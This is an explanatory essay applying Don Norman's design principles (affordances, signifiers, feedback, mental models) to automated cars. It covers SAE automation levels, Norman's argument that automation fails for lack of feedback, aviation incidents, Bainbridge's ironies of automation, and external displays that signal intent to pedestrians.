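# Don Norman's Design Principles and the Interfaces of Autonomous Vehicles

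## Norman's design terms and the people an automated car must inform

Don Norman is an American cognitive scientist and design writer. He started out as an engineer, moved into psychology, and became known for asking why people have trouble with doors, taps and light switches. His best-known book came out in 1988 as *The Psychology of Everyday Things* and was later retitled *The Design of Everyday Things*. It gave designers a vocabulary for describing how people and products interact. Automated cars are a hard test of that vocabulary because software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating, and the people in and around the car have to work out what it is doing from what they can see, hear and feel.

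The term "automated car" covers quite different products. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that driverless cars had just begun carrying passengers along the Las Vegas Strip, that robotaxi operators were adding vehicles on three continents, and that Ford was planning a hands-free system for an electric pickup priced at $28,350. A robotaxi has no human driver, so everyone in it is a passenger. A hands-free system has a person in the driver's seat, and the term "hands-free" doesn't specify whether that person may also look away.

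### Affordances and signifiers

The word *affordance* comes from the perceptual psychologist J. J. Gibson, who used it in the late 1970s for an action that the surroundings make possible for a particular person or animal. An affordance is a relationship, so it depends on both the surroundings and the person or animal. Norman explains in the 2013 edition of *The Design of Everyday Things* that a chair affords lifting to a strong adult but not to someone too weak to pick it up. An affordance exists even if nobody notices it. Norman adds in *Affordances and Design* that some affordances are dangerous and some have yet to be discovered. When a car is steering itself, the steering wheel still affords turning by hand to the person sitting behind it, whether or not that person realises it, but not to a passenger in the back seat.

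In 1988, Norman used "affordance" more narrowly. He wanted to know how people cope with an object they have never seen before, which depends on what they *think* they can do with it. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, Norman (1999) admitted that he had meant perceived affordances and had caused the resulting confusion. By then, designers said they had "put an affordance" on a screen whenever they drew a button there. Norman objected that a screen affords touching at every point, and that the drawn button only shows where a touch will do something useful. The article is inconsistent about what the drawn button is. It first counts such graphics as perceived affordances, but later says they are not affordances at all, "neither real nor perceived", only symbols that work if the user already knows the convention.

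Norman (2008), in *Signifiers, not affordances*, addressed this problem with a new term. He defined a *signifier* as any cue in the physical or social world that people can perceive and interpret, and told designers to forget affordances and provide signifiers. An affordance is no help if nobody perceives it, and the perceivable part of an affordance is a signifier anyway. The new term also covers cues that no designer planned. A traveller who runs onto a railway platform and finds it empty concludes that the train has gone. A flag on a public building shows the wind direction just as well as one put up at an airport for that purpose. Norman argued that it makes no difference to the person reading a cue whether anyone intended it. His summary of the 2013 edition lists signifiers as the only addition to the science of the original book.

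A dashboard icon that changes from grey to green when cruise control comes on is a deliberate signifier. A steering wheel that turns by itself is an accidental one. It moves because it is linked to the road wheels, but the movement also shows the driver that software is steering. Signifiers can also mislead. Norman's favourite example is a row of rubber pipes across a service road in a park, which looked like a solid barrier until a park vehicle drove over them. A person in the driver's seat of an automated car can similarly mislead a pedestrian, because they look like a driver but may be only a passenger.

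The green icon depends on convention, which Norman also stressed in 1999. Drivers have to learn that green means "cruise control is on", because nothing about the colour itself conveys it. Such conventions are slow to catch on and slow to disappear.

### Feedback, mapping and mental models

*Feedback* is information a person receives about what a system is doing and what an action has achieved. People who repeatedly press the button at a pedestrian crossing lack feedback, because nothing shows them that the system has registered the first press. When a driver presses the cruise-control switch and the icon turns green, the icon is feedback. The terms describe functions, so the same icon can also be a signifier of the car's state, as when the driver looks at it ten minutes later to check whether the system is still on.

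Norman argues that feedback must be quick, because even a tenth of a second's delay can be disconcerting. It must also be informative, and he sharply criticizes cheap devices that use a single light to signal several things by flashing once, twice, or long and then short. More feedback is not always better, so designers must prioritize it. He compares a machine that gives too much feedback to a backseat driver, who is often right but still distracting, and warns that people who hear too many announcements will ignore or switch off all of them, including the important ones.

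*Mapping* is the relationship between a set of controls and the things they control. A driver turns the steering wheel clockwise and the car goes right, so the top of the wheel moves the same way as the car. Some early cars had tillers, which the driver pushed left to go right. A good mapping also helps when software is steering, because the wheel and the car move together and the driver can tell from the wheel where the software is taking the car.

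A *mental model* is a person's working idea of how a system behaves. It can be crude and wrong in its details but still useful as long as its assumptions hold. Norman's example of a bad one comes from his old refrigerator, which had two compartments but only one thermostat and one cooling unit. One dial set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air, but their labels suggested that each dial cooled its own compartment. Each change took 24 hours to settle. A driver whose car has kept its lane and its distance without fault for a month may conclude that it detects whatever she would see. That model will work on every ordinary trip but fail when the road presents something the software cannot recognise.

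*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) points out that a product's designer has a clear idea of how it works but no way of handing that idea to the user. Users form such models from the *system image*, which is all they see: the knobs and displays, the manual, and the error messages. Norman's later book adds advertisements, salespeople and articles the user has read. For a car with automated steering, the system image includes the icon, the feel of the wheel, the product's name and the dealer's demonstration. If the name suggests more than the manual allows, the two conflict, and users are likely to rely on the name because people often leave manuals unread.

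The 1986 chapter also introduced two *gulfs*. People have goals in their own terms, such as "let the car handle the motorway", while a machine has only physical controls and states. The *gulf of execution* lies between the goal and the right action. A driver has to work out which stalk to pull, how many times, and whether the feature works on this road at all. The *gulf of evaluation* lies between the state of the machine and the person's understanding of it. A driver may not know, for example, whether the car is steering or only holding its speed. Norman divided acting and checking the result into seven stages. A person sets a goal, forms an intention, specifies a sequence of actions and executes it, then perceives the state of the system, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. Signifiers and mappings help people bridge the gulf of execution, feedback helps them bridge the gulf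 of evaluation, and a good mental model helps with both.

Norman noticed that the order changes when the job is to monitor something. An indicator drifts or an alarm goes off, and the operator has to work out what is wrong before forming any goal. This is much like the position of a driver supervising a car that steers itself, who evaluates for long spells and then suddenly needs to act. The same chapter warns of "overautomation", which turns the user into a passive observer with no control over which operations take place or how. Norman developed this concern into a full argument about feedback in 1990.

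### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an association of engineers, sets out the standard way of dividing the work of driving between person and software in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the industry as J3016. The table below combines J3016's six levels with the plain-language chart in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the public-education campaign PAVE.

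| SAE level | What the feature does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Gives warnings and momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking | The driver |
| 1: driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2: partial automation | Steers and controls speed at the same time | The driver, constantly, even with feet off the pedals |
| 3: conditional automation | Does all the driving in limited conditions | The software, but a person must take over on request |
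| 4: high automation | Does all the driving in limited conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop without help | The software |
| 5: full automation | Does all the driving wherever a competent human could | The software |

The most important boundary for design is between Levels 2 and 3. Below it, according to the online glossary *Driving Automation Definitions*, anyone who has to pay attention is still driving, even when the car is steering. The levels describe features, not whole vehicles, so one car can offer a Level 2 feature on one road and a Level 4 feature in a car park, and the role of the person inside changes with the feature.

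SAE International assigns these roles by the design of the system and the instructions to the user, regardless of how the user behaves. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, but is neglecting the role. J3016 also notes that nobody can establish a feature's level empirically. If two cars follow the same motorway lane at the same speed, one with a Level 2 feature and one with a Level 3 feature, an observer cannot tell which is which, because the difference lies in what the manufacturer expects of the human. In Norman's terms, the fact that a driver most needs to know has no natural signifier, so the system image has to supply it. J3016 defines a Level 2 feature as unable, by design, to recognise or respond to some events, so a driver who mistakes it for Level 3 may leave those events unhandled.

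So the people inside need different things. The supervising driver at Level 2 has to know what is switched on, what it cannot handle and when to step in. At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat becomes what SAE calls a "fallback-ready user", who does not have to supervise but must respond to a request to take over and notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part. The passenger in a robotaxi does not drive, and the car may have no pedals or steering wheel. She can ask the car to stop, though J3016 allows the software to delay before it gives up control. Her gulf of execution is narrow because she has only a few requests to make, but her gulf of evaluation is as wide as ever, since she may not know why the car has stopped.

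J3016 lists three "primary actors" in driving: the human user, the driving automation system, and the rest of the vehicle. Pedestrians and cyclists appear only as other road users. That is reasonable for a document that specifies who does the driving, but it means the industry's standard vocabulary has no role for most of the people who will encounter an automated car.

### People outside the car

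Pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers, police officers and firefighters did not choose the automated car and generally have no training in dealing with it. In most of Norman's examples, a person wants something the product can provide, but a pedestrian wants to cross the road and the car is in the way. Norman's terms still apply to people outside the car, but each applies differently.

The relevant *affordance* is being able to cross in front of the car. A slowing car affords this only to someone who can reach the other side in time, so a gap that is long enough for a commuter may be too short for a man with a walking stick. Unlike the affordances of a door, this one can disappear within a second or two, because it depends on what the car does next. A lamp cannot create this affordance. If a car displays the word "walk" but is not going to stop, the display is like a button drawn on a screen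 that cannot sense touch, but trusting it is much more dangerous.

Most of the *signifiers* pedestrians use to read a car are accidental. They predict its next move from its speed, braking, position and path, which are its *motion cues*. Human drivers also use glances, waves and turn signals, the last of which Norman gave a chapter in 1992. Some of these signals disappear when there is no driver. Norman describes a similar small loss in electronic books. The thickness of the remaining pages in a printed book shows a reader how near the end is, but a screen lacks this cue unless a designer deliberately replaces it.

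Norman's closest precedent is the near-silent hybrid or electric car. BMW once took him to a country road near Munich, where he closed his eyes and judged the sounds of passing electric vehicles. Blind people relied on engine noise to cross streets, although it was never designed to inform them. The US road-safety regulator found that hybrid and electric cars were considerably more likely than others to hit pedestrians, especially at low speeds, when they are almost silent. It proposed a compulsory sound below 30 km/h, about the speed at which they became as loud as a petrol car. Norman wanted the sound to alert people and let them judge the car's position, rough speed and direction, without becoming maddening. One group of blind people suggested putting rocks in the hubcaps. Norman thought this was brilliant because the noise would change automatically with the speed of the wheels, although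 he conceded that a stationary car would make no sound.

An added sound of this kind is an early relative of the *external interface*, or eHMI (external human-machine interface), which is a light, display, sound or projection that an automated car uses to signal to people outside it. With quiet cars, a regulator had evidence that people were getting hurt because they lacked a cue. Researchers disagree about whether the absence of a driver similarly deprives people of anything they need.

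*Feedback* is also hard to apply, because a pedestrian doesn't give a car commands. The nearest equivalent is stepping up to the kerb, and the feedback is whether the car slows down. Like people at the crossing button, the pedestrian may wonder whether they have been registered. *Mapping* is difficult because it can be unclear who a message is for. If one person is waiting on each kerb and a cyclist is coming up between them, a "go ahead" on the front of the car could be for any of the three. An arrow can also be ambiguous, because one that points to the viewer's right points to the car's left.

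People outside the car base their *mental model* on a lifetime among cars with human drivers, plus the news and a few chance encounters. The *system image* they get includes no manual or salesperson. It also comes from all the companies' cars together, because pedestrians meet every make on the street and are unlikely to keep a separate model for each. Norman complains that household machines use the same beeps to mean contradictory things, and it would be worse if every carmaker used its own light signals. His remedy, which he calls the principle of desperation, is to standardise if all else fails. He acknowledges that standards take years of political struggle and tend to hold back later improvements. In the case of the quiet cars, marketing departments wanted a distinctive sound for every brand, and the standards committees were still at work when his book went to press.

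Norman uses human-centred design research to find out what people will understand. Designers observe people, build a rough prototype, test it, often on about five people at a time, and revise it. In 1999 Norman insisted that designers observe people in their normal environment, which for pedestrians means a street with traffic, rather than in a laboratory.

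## Norman's argument that automation fails for lack of feedback

Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that automation works well in normal conditions but gives the people responsible for it too little feedback, so they are unprepared when conditions exceed what it can handle. In the 1980s, people often blamed accidents in high-risk industries on "overautomation" instead, the idea that machines had taken over so much that the people in charge could no longer cope when something broke. Norman took his evidence from aviation because he thought it had the best records of any industry. He presented the paper at a Royal Society meeting in June 1989 and published it the following year.

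### The three flights

In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. In Norman's account the loss was slow. The uneven thrust would have swung the plane to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had no time to work out the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

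*China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a rather different account. The flight engineer saw that the engine's gauges were not responding to the throttle and told the captain that the engine had flamed out. The crew asked for a lower altitude and tried to restart the engine at 41,000 feet, although the maximum altitude for a restart was 30,000. The plane kept losing speed. The captain then disconnected the autopilot himself to get the nose down faster. The plane rolled further to the right and entered cloud, where he could no longer tell which way up it was. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured. The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

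The crew knew the engine had failed but lost track of the plane's attitude, which the autopilot had been controlling. The case still supports Norman's claim that an autopilot can mask a growing imbalance. The crew needed to know how much the autopilot was correcting to hold the wings level. A message about the engine failure would have given them no new information.

The fuel leak fits the argument better. In a 1987 report to a NASA safety scheme, the captain of a three-engined airliner described how, soon after they levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed the fuel level in tank 3 falling, although he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, and then saw that the control wheel was cocked to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the plane began to roll. It was about 2,000 pounds out of balance,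 and fuel was streaming off the wing. The autopilot had been gradually turning the wheel to keep the plane level. Any of the three men could have seen it turning, but nobody did until the gauge made them suspicious. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal re-run of the leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer missed the wheel again, even though he had read the accident report.

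Norman also included a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed while landing on Cape Cod, killing the captain. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer. This was normal, because the captain rarely acknowledged calls and often flew low. The captain was also the airline's president and had just hired the first officer. The first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated, and had possibly already died of a heart attack. United Airlines had earlier asked captains to feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took 30 seconds to four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Norman concluded that the silence was to blame, since a silent human had much the same effect as a silent autopilot.

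He then offered a thought experiment in which one captain hands the plane to the autopilot and another hands it to the first officer to fly by hand. To both captains, the plane seems to be flying itself. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot compensates and the crew notice only by chance. The first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". That remark doesn't identify the fault, but it only has to make the captain look, as the second officer's comment about the fuel did.

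The result depends on which first officer the reader imagines. Norman's argument requires a crew that talks freely, but on Cape Cod a junior officer spoke up to a captain who habitually ignored him. Norman had some support from his colleague Edwin Hutchins, who had found that constant talk in navigation teams keeps everyone informed and helps to catch errors. But the comparison with an autopilot was untested, and Norman said he and his colleagues were still planning a formal experiment.

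### Why half-clever automation is the worst kind

Norman argued that automation had reached an intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over work that people used to do, but it could not handle every abnormality or provide the running commentary that people give one another. He wanted designers to make it either less intelligent or more intelligent. He thought machines were not yet powerful enough, whereas critics of overautomation thought they had become too powerful.

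The automated systems lacked a way to monitor themselves. A simple autopilot is a feedback loop in the engineer's sense. It repeatedly compares the plane's actual state with the desired one and corrects the difference, but it doesn't register when the corrections are getting bigger. Norman granted that any competent programmer could add a check for one particular symptom, such as increasing use of the rudder. But the next fault would involve other equipment and a slightly different anomaly, and in 1989 nobody knew how to build a system that would detect anomalies in general and report them at an appropriate time.

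Designers sometimes omit feedback out of insensitivity, but Norman also saw an understandable reason, which is that the automation works without it. An engineer assigned to keep a plane level has finished the job when the plane stays level. The omission matters only when the equipment fails or encounters something unexpected. If the equipment could handle every situation, it would need no human operator and therefore no feedback.

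Norman used alarms as his example of how not to inform people. Each instrument has a single threshold and sounds a buzzer or flashes a message when a reading crosses it. The alarms multiply, many are unreliable, and a reading can drift for an hour before it triggers one. Norman wanted continual information that people could absorb without interruption, as they follow a conversation. He admitted that nobody knew how to provide this, and that existing attempts irritated people as much as they informed them.

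### A lane-keeping system and a leaking tyre

The same problem can arise in a car. Suppose a car is travelling on a motorway at 100 km/h with its lane-keeping system on and a slow leak in the right front tyre. The soft tyre pulls the car to the right with a sideways acceleration that grows by 0.01 m/s² every minute, and the software can counter up to 0.5 m/s² by steering left. For 50 minutes the car stays in the middle of its lane and the dashboard icon stays green. The only visible sign of trouble is a steering wheel turned slightly to the left, and the driver is no more likely to notice that than the airline crew were.

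After 50 minutes the software reaches its limit and switches itself off, so the whole pull acts on the car at once. If the car is 0.8 metres from the lane marking, the time *t* it takes to get there follows from distance = ½ × acceleration × *t*². That gives *t* = √(2 × 0.8 / 0.5), or about 1.8 seconds, in which the car travels 50 metres. If the software instead kept steering at its limit, only the excess pull would move the car sideways. The car would then take about half a minute to reach the line, giving a driver who is looking much more time to react.

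If the car gives the feedback that Norman wanted, the software records at the start of the trip how much steering the car needs to go straight. After ten minutes the extra correction has reached 0.1 m/s², a fifth of the limit. The dashboard shows that the car is steering further and further left to stay straight, though it doesn't have to name the cause. The driver takes the wheel, feels the pull, and has 40 minutes to find somewhere to stop and look at the tyres.

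Deciding when to show the message is harder. A crosswind or a sloping road surface also requires steady correction, so a fixed threshold of 0.1 m/s² would trigger the message on windy bridges, and drivers would learn to ignore it. The software would have to compare corrections over many minutes and in several directions of travel. Many cars already have a tyre-pressure warning, which illustrates Norman's point that a check is easy to add once an engineer has thought of the fault. A report on steering effort would detect more faults than that warning does, such as a bent suspension arm or a sticking brake. But it would miss any problem that leaves the steering effort unchanged, such as a camera that fails to detect a stationary lorry.

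### From pilots to drivers

Norman posted the abstract of the published version, *Problem of Automation* (1990), on his website 15 years later and added that it was still relevant, especially as automation moved into the auto industry. He made the case at greater length in *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future* (2005), a column for specialists in human-computer interaction (HCI). On a visit to a carmaker's laboratory in Japan, he found that adaptive cruise control, lane control and automatic toll payment were all on the market or close to it. Together they would let a car continue along a highway for hours while the driver slept. He told the researchers that they were training drivers to be inattentive, which surprised them because they had never considered the systems in combination. He repeated his view that automation should be either absent or complete, and pointed out that an airline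 crew has minutes to respond when everything goes wrong, while a driver might have a second.

That difference in time became central to his keynote at an automated-vehicle symposium in San Francisco. A plane in trouble is often about 10 km up, and its pilots practise emergencies in simulators, many of them every six months. A driver has one to two seconds to react, and seldom gets more training after passing the licence test. Norman (2014), in *The Human Side of Automation*, therefore criticised California and other states for requiring a trained driver to sit at the controls of an automated car, ready to take over. He said that people cannot do this, even though the rule sounds sensible.

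He returned to the subject with Hutchins and Steve Casner, a NASA researcher, in *The challenges of partially automated driving* (Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016), which discusses cars already on sale that could do much of the driving in some circumstances, such as on highways. In his summary of the paper, Norman (2016) says that a driver needs at least ten seconds to notice an anomaly and work out what is happening, during which a car at 100 km/h travels roughly 300 metres. If an emergency leaves the driver only two seconds, any message that arrives with it will be too late. Feedback has to come earlier, which is possible with a leaking tyre but often impossible with an obstacle that the software has missed.

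The paper also wrongly said that the crew and the automation of an Airbus A320 had fought for control before the plane flew into trees in 1988. John Lauber, a former member of the NTSB, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown so low and slow for an air-show crowd that the plane could not clear the trees. Norman apologised and said that the paper's conclusions did not depend on the example. That seems right, since the argument about reaction times stands without it. Still, for two of his aviation stories about automation, this one and the 747, the accident reports give the captain's actions a much larger part than he did.

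### Collaboration, and the horse

By 2014 Norman wanted to change the driver's job as well as the feedback. He blamed the practice of defining levels of automation, because it encourages engineers to automate whatever they can and leave a person to do the rest at short notice. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, similarly called the US regulator's levels a liability for both design and regulation. Norman's alternative was "collaboration, not supervision". The driver would still decide where to go, where to turn and how fast to travel, while the software worked out exactly how much to steer, brake and accelerate. The car would also have to show what it was compensating for and, most critically, when it was nearing its limits. He gave parking sensors as a good model, because their beeps speed up as the car gets closer to an obstacle.

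Engineers at NASA had already outlined a partnership of this kind, and Norman listed their report among his overview readings. In *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) ask the reader to imagine cycling through a crowded park, late for an appointment and needing to check a map. The cyclist has to stop to read it, but a policeman on a horse can keep moving because the horse avoids trees and people by itself, and he can feel what it is doing through the seat and the reins. If the horse is unsure, it may slow down and try to get the rider's attention. The rider can keep the reins loose or tight, with perhaps a range of settings in between.

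Flemisch and colleagues proposed to reproduce this with a control stick that pushes back, so that the person and the software both hold it at the same time and the person takes over by gripping harder. They contrasted it with the simple spring-loaded sticks in some airliners, including Airbus models. A pilot holding one of these sticks cannot feel what the other pilot is doing or whether the plane's control surfaces are following.

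The horse is a problem for Norman's argument about intermediate intelligence. A horse can avoid a tree but cannot plan a route to an appointment, yet people have relied on horses over hazardous ground for thousands of years. Moderately intelligent automation may therefore be tolerable if it communicates constantly and by touch, which leaves the eyes free. Flemisch and colleagues cautioned that riding takes substantial training and that horses need vigilance even on routine outings, and they expected machines with the full abilities of a horse to be a long way off. Communicating by touch is also harder in hands-free driving, because drivers cannot feel anything through a wheel they are not holding.

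*Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* describes two prototypes that researchers built later, and reports pilot data. H-Mode is modelled closely on the horse and communicates largely by touch. In Conduct-by-Wire, the driver delegates whole manoeuvres to the software through a special interface. This division of labour is very close to the one in Norman's keynote.

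### Can feedback keep a passive monitor alert?

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, anticipated much of Norman's argument several years before his paper. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial process plants, she warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until it is beyond control. She therefore recommended that the equipment also monitor for unusual changes.

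But Bainbridge doubted that people could do the monitoring. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. A better display doesn't solve this, because operators will not look at it if the system hardly ever fails. Some plants made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that alarms are necessary, but this raises the question of who notices when the alarm system stops working.

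Even an alert operator may not be ready to take over. Skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. An operator also needs to understand the current situation, which takes time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking charge, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from a phone when a warning sounds has not had time to develop that understanding.

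Norman has a partial reply to Bainbridge's half-hour limit. The captain in his thought experiment does not have to keep checking a gauge, because the first officer speaks when something changes. Likewise, a driver who gets a message about the steering after ten minutes did not have to be vigilant for the first nine. The limit is a strong objection to displays that people must remember to read, but a weaker one to feedback that attracts attention when it matters. Such feedback works only for problems that the software can detect. Only the driver's own watching protects against events that a Level 2 feature cannot recognise, and Bainbridge considered that task humanly impossible. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought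 they should not build the process.

Norman later moved closer to Bainbridge's position. In the keynote, he described his 1990 paper as a warning that supervisors would become complacent, although the paper had mostly blamed the lack of feedback. He now stressed that attention wanders more as automation becomes more reliable, because the person has less to do, so he wanted drivers to keep making decisions. Bainbridge's criticism of the "Fitts list" approach, which gives people and machines the tasks that each does best, applies here too. She agreed with earlier writers that it was no longer sufficient, because it neglects how the two work together and how people maintain their skills and motivation. Norman's version is better than a bare list because the driver stays involved throughout. It is more convincing in a city than on a motorway, where the driver may have only one real decision to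 make in an hour.

Norman's co-authors Casner and Hutchins (2019) argued in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* for minimum training standards for drivers of partially automated cars. Their argument fits what Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training operators. Experiments on drivers and crash investigations are needed to determine how much any of these measures helps.

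### Full automation as the way out

Norman would rather have no supervising driver. He opened the keynote by calling himself a fan of the completely automated car, which he expected to reduce accidents, injuries and deaths dramatically. This is consistent with his 1990 paper, which argues that feedback is essential because equipment fails and a person has to cope. If nobody has to cope with failures, the reason for that kind of feedback disappears.

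Norman accepted that the industry could not reach full automation in one step. He expected partial automation to reduce the number of accidents, but thought the remaining ones might involve many vehicles and provoke a public outcry. He therefore spent most of the keynote on the transition, even though he had earlier said that automation should be either absent or complete.

Norman's aviation argument concerns operators, so it does not show that a driverless car needs to tell passengers or pedestrians anything. A robotaxi passenger who wonders why the car has stopped is not about to take control, and a pedestrian never had control. The case for informing them has to rest on Norman's wider account of how people interpret what they see, or on evidence that missing cues harm people or at least delay them.

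### Norman's criticism of human-centred design

Norman helped originate human-centred design and also criticised it. *Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful* (Norman, 2005) uses the car as a leading example. People all over the world learn to drive with roughly the same controls, which were developed without systematic user studies. Early builders copied the seating and steering of horse-drawn carriages, tried tillers and rods, and gradually settled on the present arrangement. Norman thought it worked because the builders understood the activity of driving, and he recommended "activity-centred" design. He complained that human-centred designers perfect individual screens while neglecting the sequence of a person's actions, and that products become more complicated when companies accept every request from users. He conceded that his precepts were dangerous because most designers lack the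 understanding to ignore conventional wisdom safely.

The essay drew hundreds of responses. On a mailing list for information architects, one contributor to the thread *Human-Centered Design 99% bad* objected that Norman's examples showed poor execution of human-centered design, which was no reason to abandon it. In the same thread, Miller (2005), a human-factors researcher, argued that designers should make the possibilities and constraints of a situation visible and let people create their own activity. She pointed out that Norman himself had started from this idea. In *HCD harmful?*, Norman denied that he had renounced anything. He wanted designers to spend less time inventing fictional users and more time deciding what people should be told, and what choices they should have, when things go wrong. This resembles his complaint that autopilot designers had provided for normal flights but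 neglected abnormal ones.

Norman and Verganti later made a more precise criticism in *Incremental and Radical Innovation* (2014). They compared human-centred design to a blindfolded person climbing a hill by feeling the ground on all sides and always stepping upwards. The climber will reach the top of that hill but cannot know whether there is a higher one elsewhere. Human-centred design therefore improves existing products but does not produce radically new ones, which come from new technology or from a change in what a product means to people. Norman looked for a counterexample and could not find one. In the abstract, Norman and Verganti allowed that design research might change what products mean if it addresses fundamental enough questions.

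In *Incremental Radical Innovation*, Langrish (2014) replied that biological evolution produces very new things through small steps. He argued that peaks that look separate may be joined by a ridge, and that the landscape can change, as it did for Concorde when cost per passenger came to matter more than speed. In a response printed with his letter, Norman and Verganti answered that a ridge helps a hill-climber only if it never dips, and that new technologies and meanings provide new places to start climbing. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides accept that every invention builds on earlier ones.

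Testing automated cars on people is still useful. Norman and Verganti call human-centred design invaluable once a radical product exists, because the first versions are often worse than what they replace. The risk of refining the wrong design is more serious for partial automation. A carmaker could test one warning after another on supervising drivers and improve them all without finding out that drivers shouldn't be supervising at all.

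## How one road user signals intent to another: the theory

Norman (1992), in *Turn Signals Are the Facial Expressions of Automobiles*, compared a car's lights to the facial expressions of animals, because both show others what an individual is doing or is about to do. Brake lights come on while the driver is braking. Norman thought turn signals were the only signals on a car that show what the driver intends to do before the driver does it.

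Brake lights serve the people behind a car rather than its driver, and those people often infer more from them than that the brakes are on. On an open highway, a driver who sees brake lights ahead looks for a reason and slows down too, because the lights usually mean an obstruction. But brake lights face backwards, so a pedestrian waiting in front of the car cannot see them.

Norman uses the headlight flash to show how a signal can go wrong. When two cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, the driver who flashes first is coming through if they are in Mexico, but offering to wait if they are in Britain. Norman left readers to imagine a Mexican driver meeting a British one. If the Mexican flashes first, both drive onto the bridge, and if the Briton does, both wait. The flash also announces an intention, so turn signals are not quite as unusual as Norman claimed, but its meaning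 depends on local custom.

Even a signal that everyone understands can be false. Norman mentions turn signals left flashing for blocks after a turn, and imagines a driver who signals left hoping to open a gap to dart right. He regards turn signals as an aid to communication between people, since the driver flips a lever instead of pointing or shouting. In a driverless car, software operates the signal, so other road users can no longer rely on what they know about drivers to interpret it.

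### Motion cues and added signals

According to Norman, facial expressions began as side effects of muscles preparing the mouth, lips and teeth for use. Other animals learned to read them, and many of the expressions became deliberate. Similarly, a driver brakes to slow down, but the slowing also shows a pedestrian that the car may be about to stop. A considerate driver may brake early to make this obvious.

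In *Defining interactions*, Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) call this *implicit communication*. It covers any behaviour that affects a road user's own movement or perception and also signals something to others. *Explicit communication*, such as a horn, a wave or an external interface, signals something without affecting either. Looking can also be implicit communication, because a driver who turns her head towards a pedestrian both sees him and shows that she is looking. Markkula and colleagues note that the sensors on automated cars usually don't turn towards what they detect. An automated car can therefore communicate implicitly only through its movement.

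In Norman's terms, braking both creates an affordance and signifies it, while a lamp can only signify it, perhaps falsely. Braking can also mislead, because the car may speed up again, but by then it has at least lost some speed, whereas it can light a lamp without slowing down.

*Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) classified 70 designs for external interfaces along 18 dimensions. The designs came from research papers, patents, carmakers' concepts and informal proposals made before June 2019. Only four designs used eyes and one used a smile, although Norman had predicted that machines would need the equivalent of the whole range of human expressions. The most common element was an abstract light bar, which appeared in 25 designs. Of the 70 designs, 48 used only visual signals, which excludes blind pedestrians.

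The kind of message matters most for a pedestrian. The table describes Dey and colleagues' categories in this report's terms.

| Message | Example | What must be true for a person to rely on it safely | Share of the 70 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State message about who is driving | "Driving itself" | The software is driving now | 23% |
| State message about movement | "Braking" | The car is braking now | 3% |
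| Intent message | "I am going to yield" | The car will stop and stay stopped for long enough | 56% |
| Instruction | "Walk" | The car will stop, and no other vehicle will hit the person | 29% |

The shares overlap because many designs combine several messages. The first share comes from a count of the states each design displays, and the other three come from a count of the messages each design uses to settle who goes first.

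Each row of the table requires more to be true than the one above it. The car's own systems can check whether the software is driving or the brakes are on. An intent message predicts what the car will do over the next few seconds, so it can turn out false even if the software was working properly when it displayed the message. An instruction also depends on what other road users do. If a car stops and displays "walk", it can send a pedestrian into the path of a second car overtaking in the next lane, even if the first car is working properly.

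Some designs show that the car has detected a particular person, for example with a light that follows her as she moves. This is a state message about the car's perception. It doesn't indicate whether the car will stop, since even human drivers often see a pedestrian and drive on.

### One message, several readers

Most research on these displays covers only one car and one pedestrian. Dey and colleagues found published evaluations for only 20 of the 70 designs, and each evaluation involved one automated car and one other road user. On a busy street, though, several people can see the same lamp at once.

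Dey and colleagues illustrate the problem with two people who stand in about the same position relative to the car, only one of whom has the right of way. Suppose the car displays "walk" for a woman who is about to cross in front of it. A man beside her wants to cross a different arm of the junction, where traffic is still moving. He can see the display too, and nothing about it shows that it isn't meant for him. An intent message such as "stopping" is safer because it is true for both of them and contains no instruction, though the man still has to work out whether a stopping car helps him.

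The difference between stating intent and giving advice is smaller in practice than in theory. Dey and colleagues point out that a pedestrian may take a yielding message as an invitation to cross, especially if the message is an abstract light without words. They counted a design as giving advice only if it had an obvious instructive element, so their count may leave out designs that some people read as instructions.

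A designer could address each person separately, for example by projecting a crossing onto the road at her feet or sending a message to her phone. But the more precisely a display on a car addresses individuals, the fewer of them it can usually address. Of the 70 designs, 47 broadcast their messages to everyone nearby, and only nine showed unambiguously whether a particular person could safely go. Phones and roadside equipment can in principle address many people individually, but roadside systems need large-scale installation, and phone messages can't reach someone who doesn't have her phone with her.

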